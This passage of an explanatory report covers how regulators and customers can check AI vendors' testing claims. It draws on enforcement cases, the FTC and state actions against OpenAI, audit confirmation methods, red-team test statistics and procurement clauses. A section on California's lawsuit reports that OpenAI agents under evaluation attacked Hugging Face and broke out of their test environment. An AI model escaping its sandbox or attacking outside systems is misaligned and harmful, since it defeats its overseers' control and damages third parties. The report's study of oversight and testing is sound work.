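State officials can also challenge claims about test results. Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Hallucinations are statements that a model has made up. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024.

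To be 95% confident in a rate that low, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, by the same arithmetic as for API audits. An investigator could quickly tell whether the claim was plausible by asking how many summaries the company had checked.

An older dispute about what a test covered involved HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. In January 2021 it publicised an audit by the consultancy ORCAA and quoted the auditors' finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who had read the report, argued in Fast Company that it didn't support such a broad conclusion. He wrote that the auditors had examined one particular use, and not the tools that had drawn the most criticism, such as facial analysis. Nobody disputed that ORCAA had done an audit, but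 a reader could not have determined from the press release alone which system it covered.

### What the companies had to do

The settlements cost the companies little money, although some of the other terms last for years.

| Company | Regulator and year | Payment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | FTC, 2025 | $193,000 | Stop the deceptive claims and notify customers |
| Workado | FTC, 2025 | None | Have evidence for claims, keep test records and email customers |
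| Evolv | FTC, 2024 | None | Have evidence for claims, including claims about testing, and let some schools cancel contracts |
| Presto | SEC, 2025 | None | Commit no further violations |
| Pieces | Texas, 2024 | None | Explain how it calculates advertised error rates, or hire an independent auditor |

In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not obtain refunds under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the provision it later used against Evolv. Under that section, the agency can get only an injunction, a court order requiring a company to do something or to stop.

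FTC commissioners disagreed about whether the schools' right to cancel went beyond that limit. Ferguson supported it because it only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts in the future and returned no money already paid. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) backed the complaint but argued that the cancellation right rewrote existing contracts and amounted to a refund.

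According to the order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), the right covered only schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023. It did not cover hospitals, stadiums, or schools that had first run a trial of at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more scanners.

### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Curi's *Scoop* (Axios, 2026). The agency wants marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, whose article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation began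 in the summer.

The inquiry covers safety and consumer protection in general, not only testing claims. But the FTC has asked for both marketing materials and internal records, so it can compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. Curi also reports that the FTC plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations later. If these include evaluators, the FTC could check a company's account of a test against the tester's own records, which a customer normally can't do. A demand for documents is not an accusation, and the FTC may find nothing to pursue.

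### The lawsuits by nine states

On the same day, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI. They accuse the company of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. They want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. The suits make claims under state consumer protection laws, according to the Associated Press report in BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026).

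The central dispute is whether OpenAI misrepresented how safe ChatGPT is, rather than who tested it. Test records could still become important evidence, because if OpenAI cites its evaluations to defend a safety claim, the states can ask which version it tested and whether other results contradicted the claim.

In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies.

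California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were undergoing cybersecurity evaluations. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about its safety practices.

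According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state seeks $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations.

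The allegation concerns how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about them, not whether it invented a test. The two totals may also reflect different definitions of an incident, which a court would have to examine. OpenAI says it is working on the problem of misaligned models. It also says the case targets an issue faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In an August report, it had already acknowledged that its models broke out of their test environment and said it was introducing stricter isolation and more monitoring.

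### What investigations uncover, and what they miss

A company can leave a bad result out of a system card or press release without writing anything false. An investigator can demand the records behind the claim, including results the company did not publish. California's figure of more than 80 incidents came from such an investigation. The Evolv emails show why drafts matter too, since they recorded changes that a reader could not have detected in the published report.

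Enforcement usually comes late. Workado's advertisements ran from at least November 2022 until June 2024, and the FTC announced its case in April 2025, ten months after they stopped. The FTC says that in October 2022 an Evolv scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student at a school. The court approved the settlement with Evolv in December 2024, more than two years later. An AI developer might replace its model several times in that period, so a case could end with a finding about a product that nobody uses any more.

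The FTC also needs a claim specific enough to check. It could compare "98.3% accuracy" with the students' results. If the clinic's supplier wrote only that it "takes safety seriously", an investigator would struggle to say what evidence the supplier should have had, and a company that doesn't mention testing has no testing claim to support.

This gives cautious companies a reason to be vague. Evolv once described its goal as creating "weapons-free zones" and later changed it to "safer experiences". The new wording may be more honest, but it is much harder to disprove. A lawyer might similarly advise a developer to remove the testers' names, the snapshot and the scores from its system card, because a regulator could challenge each detail. Customers would then lose the information they need to check the claim themselves.

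A company can face FTC action even over a vague claim, because the agency can act on what an advertisement implies. DoNotPay's slogan didn't mention testing, but the FTC asked what tests supported it. Reporting laws such as California's SB 53 also stop the largest developers from staying silent.

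## How can a customer check a supplier's claim?

The clinic's manager can ask the integrator for documents but cannot order it to hand them over, as the FTC can. Still, a supplier has a reason to answer a customer who might leave. The manager can trace the claim "our assistant has been red-teamed by independent experts" to the people who did the work, confirm it with them and run a small test of the assistant. A contract can then require the supplier to tell the clinic when the facts behind the claim change.

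### Tracing the claim

The manager should ask the integrator in writing for:

1. the name of the organisation that did the red teaming, and of its client
2. the testers' report, or as much of it as the integrator may share
3. the exact identifier of the snapshot they attacked
4. the configuration, meaning the system prompt, the tools and the safeguards that were on
5. the dates of the work.

Suppose the integrator replies that the developer commissioned the work in March, and sends the system card, which names the testers and the snapshot. The integrator adds that nobody has red-teamed the assistant itself. The manager can probably believe this statement, because a company has little reason to invent something that makes its product look worse.

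The manager then needs the identifier that the integrator's software sends to the host, which an engineer can copy from the software's settings in a minute. It has to be the full snapshot name, not a family name such as "GPT-4o". In the clinic's case, the two identifiers differ because the product moved to a newer snapshot in June. Even if they matched, they would show only which model the integrator had requested. Checking which model produced the responses would require a substitution test or evidence from the host.

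### Asking the testers directly

To check a company's stated bank balance, auditors write to the bank and have it reply directly to them. The international standard for such confirmations from outsiders is ISA 505, which New Zealand adopted as XRB's *ISA (NZ) 505 External Confirmations* (2011). Under it, the auditor, not the company under audit, must choose whom to ask, check the address and send the request. The American standard, PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), also has a section on keeping control of the process.

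A fraud at the American futures broker Peregrine shows why the address matters. According to *Release Number 6675-13* (2013) from the CFTC, the US futures regulator, Peregrine's accounting staff gave the auditor the request form and an envelope. She sent the form to a post office box that the firm's head, Russell Wasendorf, secretly controlled, and he returned it with a bank employee's forged signature. The CFTC found that Peregrine eventually claimed to hold more than $200 million of customers' money in an account whose balance had averaged about $15.7 million since 2005.

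The clinic's manager should therefore find the testers' contact details independently, for example through a professional body or a company register, and not use a link in the report. People asked to confirm a statement may agree without checking it, so XRB suggests a "blank" request, which leaves the other party to fill in the facts. The manager could ask "Which model did you test, when, for whom and with which safeguards?" instead of "Did you test this model in March?" Blank requests take more effort to answer, so fewer people may reply.

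If the reply comes by email, the manager can telephone to check that the testers sent it. If they answer only by telephone, the manager should ask them to put it in writing. Asking them to reply only if something is wrong would be a much weaker check, because silence could mean that nobody read the message.

Testers may refuse to answer because they have signed a confidentiality agreement. The manager can ask the integrator to get the developer's written permission for them to reply. When an auditor's client refuses such permission, the auditor has to ask why and look for evidence that the reason is valid, since the refusal could be an attempt to hide fraud. If the developer refuses, the clinic can also ask why, but it may have no way to check the answer. If the testers never reply, the manager can look for an account of the work on the testers' website.

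With the testers' reply, the manager can record what supports each fact:

| Fact | Evidence | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders attacked a model in March | Written reply | The testers |
| The developer commissioned the work | Written reply and system card | The testers and the developer |
| The assistant changed snapshots in June | Software settings | The integrator alone |
| The host serves the snapshot requested | Host's documentation | The host alone |
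| Nobody has red-teamed the assistant | Integrator's reply | The integrator, against its own interest |

### What 300 clean answers show

The clinic can also test the assistant it uses now. Suppose the integrator provides a copy connected to a calendar of invented patients. Staff first agree on what counts as a failure, then send the copy 300 messages to try to obtain someone else's appointment, and find no failures.

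The arithmetic is the same as for API audits. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, p is 0.0099, so the clinic can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper bound. With 30 trials and no failures, the true rate could still be almost 10%. With 3,000, the bound falls to 0.1%.

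Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the harm each failure could cause and the number of messages. If 1,000 people a month tried similar messages, that rate would mean about ten disclosures of private information a month. The clinic would need a much larger test to rule that out.

The trials also have to be independent. If staff found one trick and reworded it 300 times, they would learn little about other tricks. The bound also does not apply to a determined attacker, who will keep changing approach until something works.

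### When a small test contradicts a supplier's figure

Now suppose the integrator claims that the assistant mishandles 2% of messages. The clinic tries 200 and counts 12 failures, where the claim would lead it to expect about four. The chance of 12 or more failures at a true rate of 2% is:

P = Σ C(200, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 12 to 200

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 200 messages fail. The result is about 0.0008, so chance alone would produce so many failures less than once in a thousand tests. Smaller excesses are much less conclusive:

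| Failures in 200 trials | Chance of at least that many if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|
| 4 | 57% |
| 6 | 21% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 12 | 0.08% |

With six failures, the clinic would have measured a 3% failure rate but would have no good reason to accuse the supplier. With 12, the true rate for messages like the clinic's is probably between about 3% and 10%.

This contradicts the supplier's claim only if the clinic's messages resemble the ones the supplier tested. Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of ordinary messages and 11% of manipulative ones. The supplier tested a mixture of 90% ordinary and 10% manipulative messages, and correctly reported a failure rate of 2%. If the clinic's 200 messages were half ordinary and half manipulative, the expected failure rate would be 6%, or 12 failures, and both tests would be accurate.

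Before running the test, the clinic should therefore ask how the supplier chose its messages and what it counted as a failure. Better still, the clinic could draw 200 cases at random from the supplier's own set and use the same marking rules. If the assistant failed 12 of them, it would be hard to blame the result on different messages or marking. A good result would be less informative, because the supplier might have adjusted the assistant to pass those cases. A second set, written by the clinic's staff, would help check for that.

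### What developers promise their customers

The integrator can safely promise the clinic only what it controls or what another company has promised it. Developers have traditionally promised very little. Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the standard terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five provided their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality, reliability and accuracy, and excluded liability for most kinds of damages. Most capped liability at $200 or less, or at what the customer had paid.

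Anthropic's terms went furthest, requiring a business that used its models through the API to compensate Anthropic for essentially any claim related to that use, even if the business had followed the terms. The Future of Life Institute argued at the time that the EU should regulate developers directly, because small companies lacked the bargaining power to get better terms.

Those terms are three years old, and companies revise them often. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, protect API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. That protection is valuable to an integrator, but it is not a promise about safety testing. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements*, a page from an archive of online terms, lists such a clause in OpenAI's business terms and classes it as common, found on 292 of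 352 platforms.

A careful integrator would therefore refuse to guarantee that the model is safe, but it could still guarantee facts it knows, such as which snapshot it requests and whether it has commissioned its own test.

### How the US government buys AI

The US government has far more bargaining power than a clinic, and its purchasing rules are public. In December 2025, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told federal agencies what documents to request when they buy a language model. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which issued the memo as M-26-04. Agencies must ask for at least:

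- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
- a way to report bad outputs.

The memo covers factual accuracy and political neutrality, not safety in general. None of the four items has to identify who did the testing. An integrator could apparently meet the request for a card by forwarding the developer's card.

The memo notes that resellers and integrators may have less information than the developer, and that what they can provide depends on the developer's cooperation. When a model comes inside another product, agencies must still ask how it was developed and operated. For more detail, they can ask a vendor that didn't develop the model to disclose the filters, system prompts and fine-tuning the vendor added. For the clinic, that answer would show how far the assistant differs from the model in the March report.

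Agencies may also ask for bias test results and methods, but the vendor can supply these from its own tests. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

A newer contract clause gives the government more ways to check for itself. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, adopted the clause effective 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of a model for safety, truthfulness and bias, and may suspend its use at any time. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) adds that the government can test the system as its users receive it.

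The clause also requires a contractor to report a material change that weakens safeguards within seven days of identifying it, and to describe how it evaluated the change and what harm it found. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and new versions at the same time, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one.

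These duties are weaker when another company controls the model, because the contractor can't keep it running after that company switches it off. If the company retires the model, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide early access to the successor.

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept with a click. The contractor must pass its duties on to certain subcontractors and show compliance through their signed statements and records of its own checks. But a company counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. During the consultation, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as Will reports. That makes sense for protecting data,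 but it could leave a gap in checking claims about testing. If a cloud company hosts the model, the developer might never handle government data and so not count as a subcontractor, even though it would hold the red-teaming records.

### Terms for a clinic

Zava recommends that private buyers copy the structure of the GSA clause without assuming that they have GSA's bargaining power. For the clinic, a short schedule to the contract could cover the main points:

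1. The integrator names the current snapshot and gives notice before it changes the model, system prompt, tools or filters.
2. The clinic can see the test reports that the integrator holds, contact the testers, and inspect the integrator's records if a claim is in doubt.
3. The clinic can test a copy of its own assistant, and has time to do so before a change takes effect.
4. The integrator guarantees specific statements about who tested what and when. The clinic can leave without penalty if one proves false.
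5. The integrator asks the host and developer for matching terms and tells the clinic which ones they refuse.

Under the fourth term, the clinic would not have to prove that the integrator meant to deceive anyone. The term's value depends on the rest of the contract, because a low cap on liability could leave the clinic with little more than the right to end the agreement. The fifth term may produce mostly refusals, but the clinic would then know which facts nobody had promised to keep true.

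Advance notice of a model's retirement is only useful if the clinic has tests ready. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot on 30 November. If an integrator had passed that on within a week, its customers would have had more than seven weeks to try the replacement. A clinic that had saved its 300 messages and marking rules could have repeated the test in that time. It would also have needed working tools, and Zava points out that OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation service, Evals, to shut down on 30 November too.

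### What a small buyer can get

A single clinic can probably get the snapshot's name, the system card, the testers' name if the developer has published it, and a promise of notice from the integrator. A small integrator may also agree to provide a test copy, particularly before the clinic signs or renews. The clinic has almost no chance of auditing the developer or changing its terms, so it should focus on the integrator, which wrote the claim and needs the clinic's business more than the developer does.

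Clinics could afford better evidence by sharing the work. If 40 clinics split the bill for a $20,000 red-teaming exercise on the assistant, each would pay $500. They could choose the tester together and receive the report directly, so the integrator would have less influence over the choice and the report. One confirmation from the tester would then serve all of them. The report should describe any settings that vary between clinics, because a test of an assistant that only books appointments wouldn't cover one that can also open medical records.

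Clinics could pool small tests as well. If ten clinics each ran 30 different trials without a failure, each alone could rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Together they would have 300 trials and could rule out rates above about 1%, provided they all used the same version and their trials were independent. They could also compare the documents the supplier sent them, and would notice if two clinics had received different accounts of the same test.

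A hospital group, professional association or public health service could organise this and negotiate one set of terms for its members. GSA already does this for federal agencies. It planned to add its AI clause in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, the standing contracts that agencies across the government buy from, so that each agency would not have to negotiate its own.
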